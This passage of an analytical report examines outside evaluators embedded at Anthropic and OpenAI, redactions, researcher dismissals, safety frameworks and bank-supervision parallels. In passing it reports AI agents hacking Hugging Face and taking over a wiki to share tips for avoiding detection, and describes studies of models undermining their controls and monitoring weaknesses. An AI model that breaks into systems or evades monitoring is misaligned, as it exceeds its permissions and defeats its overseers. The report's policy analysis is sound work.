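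Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company could remove any non-public information, and said it aimed to remove confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

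Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since a rival that learned which research methods worked best could use them to move faster. But the same reason could justify removing almost any evidence about the speed of research, which METR was there to assess. The published estimate does give rivals a measure of Anthropic's progress, and METR released it within a week of finishing its work. Such prompt information makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a range of 1.3 to 3 is probably too wide for a rival to tell whether Anthropic was keeping a promise to slow down.

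On 27 November, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called it a trade-off Anthropic continues to assess. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public.

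Anthropic also narrowed the assessment partway through by dropping METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. Superalignment's members could have used this kind of check on OpenAI's promise of computing power. The check at Anthropic would also have supplied a figure that has to be assumed in Gan's race model.

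The access nevertheless revealed that Anthropic was less certain about how much AI had sped up its research than its public report suggested. The public version, published in August, said the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of 2. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

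In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold the company had set for itself. Even a difference as small as that between 1.97 and 2 could affect whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less basis for METR's objection.

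### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September 2026, including one that gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme as a pilot, and each organisation has a different job:

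- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **Transluce**, which builds tools for examining AI behaviour, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It will ask how well they detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
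- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's internal monitoring.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

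The assessors can use some of the resources available to OpenAI's researchers. Depending on the assessment, these include unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the chosen training run and the agreed access.

Goodfire's role is the least like an inspection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may show that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still closer to a supplier than to an auditor because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

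Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats this right as essential to the agreement.

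A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company skipped a safety test. Apollo could publish this if it found a record of the omission or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If Apollo found no record and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not report what the engineer said.

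Such statements are arguably worth checking, since employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story. But the company itself does the checking. Asking it to confirm a statement also reveals what someone said and, in a small team, possibly who said it. An engineer who realises this may say less to Apollo.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-level access, and Mowshowitz argues that the pilot does not meet that promise. He still welcomes the pilot, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Other safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which asked companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators.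 The pilot could satisfy the accord without meeting Altman's broader promise.

The table compares the arrangements at the two companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the evaluators** | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **Who pays** | Donors pay for METR's work, and Anthropic pays Accenture | Donors pay for METR's work; Goodfire's role resembles a supplier's |
| **Who can remove them** | Anthropic, although it has promised ongoing access | OpenAI, which can also let short pilots end |
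| **What they can see** | METR sees nearly as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Resources selected for each assessment |
| **Who controls publication** | METR controls its conclusions, and Anthropic can redact non-public information | Apollo writes its reports, but OpenAI can seek redactions and limits the use of staff interviews |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives more access than OpenAI's arrangements and is meant to last longer. OpenAI has invited more specialist safety organisations, so it depends less on one group's methods, but most of them will examine different things and cannot easily check one another's work. Access alone is also not enough to judge by, because METR's evaluators saw a great deal at Anthropic that they could not share.

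Both companies already had outside reviews to build on in the autumn. METR had examined Anthropic's internal monitoring in March. On 22 October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified the repairs. A follow-up visit could show whether the work led to a lasting improvement.

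### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI

None of the other four companies appears to have announced a comparable group of embedded evaluators by early December 2026. Google and Meta have taken a partial step by joining the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR used models and information from the participants to judge whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, but it does not place evaluators inside Google or Meta.

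METR also names Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments, but not Microsoft or SpaceXAI. Microsoft and xAI, the AI business that is now part of SpaceXAI, have published safety policies. A policy can commit a company to tests, but outsiders can't tell from the policy whether staff run them.

In-house teams at these companies have also proved easy to close. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, although it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to generative AI. Both teams worked more on fairness and social harms than on loss of control, but managers had the same power over them that OpenAI's managers had over Superalignment.

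Google's best-known dispute involved the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru left in December 2020 after an argument over a paper about the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her messages for evidence of how it had treated Gebru, for moving confidential documents out of the company. Google cited a breach of its information rules and Mitchell's supporters saw retaliation, as also happened with OpenAI's dismissals nearly six years later.

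### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and other companies. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine its records of that incident, and Korbak was their technical contact.

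The researchers say that OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outsiders. Balesni wrote that in his final call the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and did not put the reason in writing. Wang, by contrast, says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to it for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

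OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). An internal memo that OpenAI gave NPR reads, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In its public response, also covered in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said the dismissals resulted from a thorough investigation. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

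The two accounts partly overlap. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. An employee may break the rules on disclosure while honestly trying to help an evaluator, and the company may punish the breach more severely because it dislikes the contact. Deciding which explanation is right would require seeing the messages, the rules in force at the time and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. OpenAI published its conclusion that week but not this evidence.

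Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI kept the relationship, and METR was one of the four organisations in the November agreements. The researchers also warned that their former colleagues would become afraid to speak, and it is harder to check whether that has happened. METR's assessment at Anthropic relied on about fifteen staff interviews, and evaluators at OpenAI will need similar conversations. Two dismissals that the researchers link to conversations with evaluators could easily produce the self-censorship that Charnock and colleagues feared, even if OpenAI had good grounds for both.

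A clear written agreement on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both sides. Having someone outside management review a dismissal that involves contact with an evaluator would also help. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion between those researchers and its own staff. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

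### Whether METR can check Anthropic

METR now works inside both companies, so doubts about its independence affect much of the evidence on embedded evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic announced METR's new access. It is especially scathing about Amodei's comparison with the supervisors that governments place in banks.

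METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. One member of the team behind METR's November report had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The disclosure lets readers take the conflict into account, but a stricter rule would have kept the person off the assessment.

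METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from frontier companies' employees or at their direction. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. Gyges points out that tokens are worth money. METR would also find it hard to do without them, because testing a model means running it many times.

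METR also has indirect links to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving also supported the organisation from which METR split off. Gyges adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving financed. Gyges suspects that the funder expected the money to reach METR, but admits that this is unproven.

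METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The RAND grant equals about a seventh of that. METR's published supporters also include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute, so it could probably survive the loss of any one donor. But METR bans donations only from company employees, not from investors, and a donor with shares in Anthropic has a similar interest in a mild report. Publishing the size of each donation and whether the donor holds shares in AI companies would make such conflicts of interest easier to judge.

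Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and doubts that more than a tiny fraction work directly on evaluations. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, so the essay may underestimate its capacity. Still, six people equal more than a fifth of those 27, and Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. METR can't watch everything a company that size does, particularly while it also works at OpenAI.

A small team can still find errors if it has a narrow question and good access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. It expected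 Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

In May, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It published this while hoping for further access, and in November it criticised both Anthropic's wording and the effect of the redactions. This is good evidence that METR doesn't only repeat what the company wants to hear. However, in both reviews of automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. In May it based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It is easier to say that a company has argued badly for the right conclusion than to say that its next product is too dangerous to release.

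**Removal.** Gyges's argument is strongest on this point. Anthropic invited METR and can withdraw the invitation, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and it has previously tried to correct the impression that it is an auditor. Its right to publish gives it some protection, because Anthropic would look bad if it expelled an evaluator straight after a harsh report.

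A company can also restrict an evaluator without expelling it. When Anthropic dropped the check on its computing power, METR kept its desks and published the rest of its work. METR could tell the public that the check had not happened but could not make Anthropic carry it out.

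## Whether competing developers have followed or retreated

Anthropic invited in evaluators partly because it hoped other developers would do the same. Its founders have long argued that one company's good practice can improve a whole industry. The spread of written safety policies since 2023 and the public promises of September 2026 are the two best tests of that claim.

### The race-to-the-top theory

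Amodei describes three ways a careful company could make the whole field safer. Competitors can use the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match those practices. Its detailed reports on risk also help the public oversee AI companies. He says the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He thinks people underestimate these effects because, like Adam Smith's invisible hand, they are often implicit and decentralised.

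He admits that a leading company can "pull others upward with more force" but also speeds up the field. He says a company that is behind still has some influence, but less.

His central claim is that Anthropic's existence can lower the total risk from AI. A list of practices that rivals copied cannot settle this, because the total also includes the harm from faster progress. Suppose copied practices reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but faster progress left less time for safety research and added 3 percentage points. The chance would then be 11%, so Anthropic would have increased the total risk even though its influence on rivals was good.

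### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models and what safeguards it will require if it finds them. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Thirteen organisations had one by October 2025, according to the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The table shows when the best-known frameworks appeared and when companies began to make their safeguards depend on what competitors were doing.

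| Date | Company | What it published | How it treated rivals' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **September 2023** | Anthropic | First policy | Might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency" |
| **December 2023** | OpenAI | First framework | No provision |
| **May 2024** | Google DeepMind | First framework | No provision |
| **October 2024** | Anthropic | Revised policy | Might lower safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
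| **February 2025** | Google DeepMind | Second version | Adoption may depend on whether others do the same |
| **February 2025** | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | First frameworks | Compare a model's dangers with what is already available |
| **April 2025** | OpenAI | Second version | Might adjust safeguards, on several conditions |
| **September 2025** | Google DeepMind | Third version | Drops the February sentence but may still adjust security |

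The timing and structure of the early safety frameworks are consistent with other developers imitating Anthropic. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, Google DeepMind eight months after and Meta seventeen months after. The early frameworks also had a similar structure, with stricter safeguards once a model passed a capability threshold.

Governments were asking for the same thing, however. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a third summit in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the month of the Paris summit. The deadline explains that timing much better than Anthropic's example, which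 had been available for well over a year. Anthropic probably had more influence on what the frameworks contained, since it had given governments and companies a working model to copy.

Newer frameworks are even weaker evidence of imitation. California passed a law in 2025, SB 53, that requires large frontier developers to publish one.

### Permission to match a less careful rival

Williams and colleagues report that at least six companies' frameworks refer to the risk their models add compared with competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI are the most explicit about how this comparison could lead them to lower their safeguards. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed it to do so if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's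 version requires it to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a safeguard that costs a careful company money and customers may protect nobody if a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model. But a company that relies on this argument has to be right about the rival's capabilities and safeguards, and about how its own change affects the total risk.

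Williams and colleagues think all three are hard to establish. Developers struggle to measure even their own models. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure may be too ready to believe those safeguards are weak.

The effect on total risk depends on the kind of harm. Criminals may not know that a riskier model exists, may find it awkward to switch, or may do more damage by using two models together. Accidents increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and its chatbot seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them, or 100 people. A careful company has 90 million users and harms 1 in a million, or 90 people. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to match, it harms 900 people, and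 the total rises from 190 to 1,000. The risk of losing control also adds up. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

Even accurate judgements could lower standards. One company's lapse could let several others follow at once, so that the least responsible developer would set the standard for everyone. Companies could also take many small steps that each add little risk. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival only partly prevents this, because its safeguards could be only very slightly stronger.

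The order of publication in the table does not prove that one company influenced another. Google DeepMind added a clause about competitors four months after Anthropic broadened its own, and OpenAI did so two months later. If Anthropic's example spread the frameworks, it may have spread these exceptions too, but all three companies could equally have been reacting to the same competition.

A clause only permits a company to retreat, and the company hasn't done so until it uses the clause. Williams and colleagues also point out a legal reason not to use it. A company that has recognised a danger and installed a safeguard will find it hard to argue in court later that the harm was unforeseeable.

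### Anthropic's retreat from its own promise

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. Apart from the exceptions for less careful rivals, earlier versions had committed it to hold back more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. The third version dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk, and METR has since reviewed some of them.

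Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that binding commitments by one company made little sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly. This is unusually direct evidence that competitors affect a developer's safety policy, because the company gave their behaviour as a reason for a change that weakened a promise.

Anthropic can argue that keeping the promise would have removed a careful company from the race without slowing anyone else. The two-company game supports this, since a company that is careful alone gets the worst payoff. But the argument also counts against the race to the top, because Anthropic still did not trust its rivals to stop if it stopped, more than two years after its 2023 policy, even though they had copied the policy's form.

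### The pledges of September 2026

Calls for a slower pace had grown over the summer. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. It described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. By mid-July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the government's role.

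Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Researchers later discovered that OpenAI's agents had earlier taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for avoiding detection. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that these incidents and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic alarmed politicians and the public.

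In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up AI research and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. He said Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators whatever other companies did, and he asked governments to make other frontier companies do the same.

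Leaders of competing developers replied within hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the companies needed to pace frontier development. At 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported embedded evaluators, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026). Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reported that he backed deliberate pacing.

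Of these statements, Altman's was the clearest promise about his own company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. Agreeing that Amodei is right, or that his direction is correct, does not oblige a company to admit evaluators.

On Friday, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said in a Fortune interview that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision was apparently expensive, but it was not a response to the essay unless Altman knew what Amodei was about to publish.

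### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft did not sign.

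The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
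- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it says that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

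The board committee is a useful addition because it gives evaluators someone to report to above management. The accord calls for less access than Amodei had pledged, since an outside auditor could assess a company's controls without the continuing, employee-like access he described.

### What the companies had done by December

| Company | Response to the essay | Signed the accord | Embedded evaluators by early December |
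|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Made the pledge | Yes | METR with broad access, and Accenture |
| **OpenAI** | Promised to follow | Yes | Pilots with four organisations, with narrower access |
| **Google** | Hassabis endorsed the direction | Yes | None announced |
| **SpaceXAI** | Musk agreed | Yes, as xAI | None announced |
| **Microsoft** | Nadella supported evaluators | No | None announced |
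| **Meta** | Not among the early supporters | Yes | None announced |

Anthropic carried out the main part of its pledge within five weeks, though its redactions limited what the public learned. OpenAI took about nine weeks to announce a programme that NPR found much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was backing away from the stronger promise. If he is right, the accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet. He still hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access.

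It is harder to tell whether anyone slowed down. On the night of the pledges, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, writing, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic had committed to evaluators and said that slowing the whole frontier required coordination. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, published in November, averages a period that began in October 2025, so it cannot show whether the pace changed after September.

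Microsoft has gone further in what it asks of governments. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for a discussion about banning the most dangerous capabilities. Calling for compulsory testing places little burden on Microsoft unless such testing becomes law.

### Why OpenAI moved and Google did not

Anthropic's example is only one possible cause of its rivals' actions. The public was frightened, midterm elections were 51 days away and members of Congress wanted to act. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, similarly suggests that Amodei's plan might last longer than earlier safety initiatives because it could keep legislators from intervening.

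Amodei was asking for laws that would bind his own company, so a wish to avoid regulation does not explain everything. But a company that expects a law anyway may ask for one in the hope of shaping it. A wish to avoid regulation better explains the behavior of companies that only praised the plan.

Google and OpenAI both saw Anthropic's example, faced the possibility of new laws and signed the accord, but by December only OpenAI had announced embedded evaluators. Something particular to OpenAI must therefore have mattered too, and the obvious candidate is its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had already let METR investigate that incident in August, before Amodei made his pledge, so it did not need Anthropic's example to start admitting outsiders.

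Anthropic also seems to have influenced OpenAI. Altman endorsed the same arrangement on the same day and said OpenAI would copy it. METR's three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, published in October, closely resembled its exercise at Anthropic in March. METR probably carried the idea from one company to the other, and this kind of imitation requires no competition for staff or customers. But OpenAI does compete closely with Anthropic for both, as the race-to-the-top theory requires, so the incident is not the only difference between OpenAI and Google.

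The Hugging Face attack and political pressure probably made OpenAI willing to accept more scrutiny, and Anthropic's pledge probably affected the timing and form of that scrutiny. This remains a judgement, since only one company has followed and several have not yet done so.

### The case against relying on a race to the top

Critics of the theory accept that competition can make products safer. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT too flattering, and Altman promised on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive that day. OpenAI had a strong reason to act quickly because customers had noticed the fault and disliked it. Ordinary users don't make such complaints about a weakness that helps someone build a weapon.

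Critics mainly argue that pressure on companies to be safer does not ensure that all of them are safe enough. Meta took seventeen months to publish a framework, and publishing one is among the easiest steps a developer can take. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of adopting an important safeguard in time, the chance that all four do is only about 41%. One company's failure to adopt a safeguard matters most for dangers that a single careless company can create. For harms that add up across companies, such as bad medical advice, adoption by three of the four would still help a great deal.

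Anthropic's best reply is that it does not rely on the race to the top alone. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and has proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Voluntary practice can prepare for such a law by showing that a measure is possible. Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published one in 2023, and California required them two years later. Amodei can also argue that partial improvement is better than none while Congress decides what to do.

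This reply answers the charge that Anthropic expects competition to be enough, but not the objection that Anthropic's presence at the frontier speeds up the race. Amodei responds to that objection that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also says that the company's record supports its strategy, but that record includes a promise Anthropic withdrew because of its competitors.

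### What would count as evidence of influence

A public endorsement is weak evidence of influence, because a company would probably make one whether or not a rival had influenced it. Suppose an observer initially sees a 30% chance that Anthropic's example is changing a rival's conduct. Suppose also that the rival would endorse the plan 90% of the time if this were true, and 60% of the time otherwise, because of public alarm alone. The endorsement should then raise the observer's estimate only to 39%.

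Now suppose the rival delays a valuable release until embedded evaluators finish their work. If the probability of this is 40% when Anthropic's example matters and 5% when it does not, the observer's belief that it matters should rise from 30% to 77%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any promise. Conduct is better evidence when it requires a sacrifice and a developer would rarely do it for other reasons.

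Matching details are also evidence of influence. Two companies that respond separately to the same scandal may both hire evaluators, but they are unlikely to choose the same unusual contract terms. Internal papers would be better evidence. The case for influence would be strong if they showed that a company's board approved a safeguard after reading a comparison with Anthropic's, and that the company's plans from the month before did not include it. Embedded evaluators could ask for such papers and report why a practice changed without revealing technical secrets.

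Claims about retreats need the same standard of proof. A company that weakens a safeguard after a rival's release may be reacting to the rival, or it may have learned that the safeguard did not work. If OpenAI ever used its clause, the reason would be easier to judge, because the company has promised to acknowledge the change and share information about how its safeguards compare with the rival's.

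OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo Research, which could both finish by the spring of 2027, will soon provide more evidence. If OpenAI renews them with broader access after the alarm over Hugging Face has faded and without a law requiring it, competition with Anthropic will become a more convincing explanation. If it lets them lapse while Anthropic keeps its evaluators, the events of September will look more like a response to a crisis.

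## What other industries show

Evaluators have worked inside AI companies for only a few months, but government inspectors have worked in American banks and nuclear plants for decades. Aircraft makers' employees check designs on the regulator's behalf, and crash-test organisations publish scores that let buyers compare cars. The banking, nuclear and aviation cases are mainly about the independence of safety staff. Crash ratings are the closest parallel to a market advantage open to any company, because any carmaker can earn a good score.

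### Thrifts that lost their supervisors

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors governments place in banks. The best evidence that bank supervisors reduce risk comes from a regional bank's move from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983. Its staff supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly lent money for homes, in five southern states. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving, which left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts. Supervision did not return to normal for about two years.

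*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares the federally chartered thrifts in this district with those elsewhere. All of them had to follow the same rules, so the comparison isolates the effect of having supervisors to enforce those rules. By the end of 1985, the thrifts without supervisors had raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points more than other thrifts. They also grew 15 to 21% more.

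These thrifts' reported capital, the cushion a bank has against losses, rose by 0.2 to 0.4% of assets relative to other thrifts, which made them look slightly safer than before. But they achieved this with accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets, when the average thrift reported capital of only about 3.5%.

Texas had an oil and property boom in these years, which could have explained the extra risk. Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas alone with neighbouring Missouri, where oil mattered little. They found no increase in risk at similar commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors from the thrifts. The thrifts also stopped adding risk in early 1986, when other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week inspection campaign. By a rough calculation, the gap in supervision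 caused 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

Supervision and examination of the district's thrifts declined at the same time. Examiners checked the books for technical violations but had no authority to question what a loan was worth. Supervisors could judge the quality of loans and managers, and could ask a thrift's board for corrections. Most of the supervisors left and the number of examinations fell by 28%, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2021, names both in its title, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*.

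Closer supervision may not hurt a bank's business much. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared large American banks that received more attention from supervisors with similar banks that received less. The closely watched banks held less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. In AI terms, their safety tax was close to zero. The safety tax for a frontier AI developer could be larger if supervision delayed its releases.

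The thrift study is good evidence that written rules restrain companies less when nobody is there to enforce them. It also gives some support for having an industry as a whole pay its evaluators, because the supervisors restrained individual thrifts even though they worked for regional banks that the thrifts owned, under a federal board. However, the supervisors had capital rules to enforce and a federal board that could order a thrift to stop a practice, while METR has neither at Anthropic or OpenAI.

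The commercial banks competed with the thrifts for some of the same business but did not copy their risky lending. Those banks still had their own supervisors, so this case does not show whether unsupervised rivals would have joined a race to the bottom.

### An examiner who grew too close to his bank

Supervisors also need to stay independent of the banks they supervise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, supervised Riggs Bank in Washington. From 1997 onwards, OCC examiners repeatedly found serious weaknesses in the bank's controls against money laundering. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004) describes what happened to their findings.

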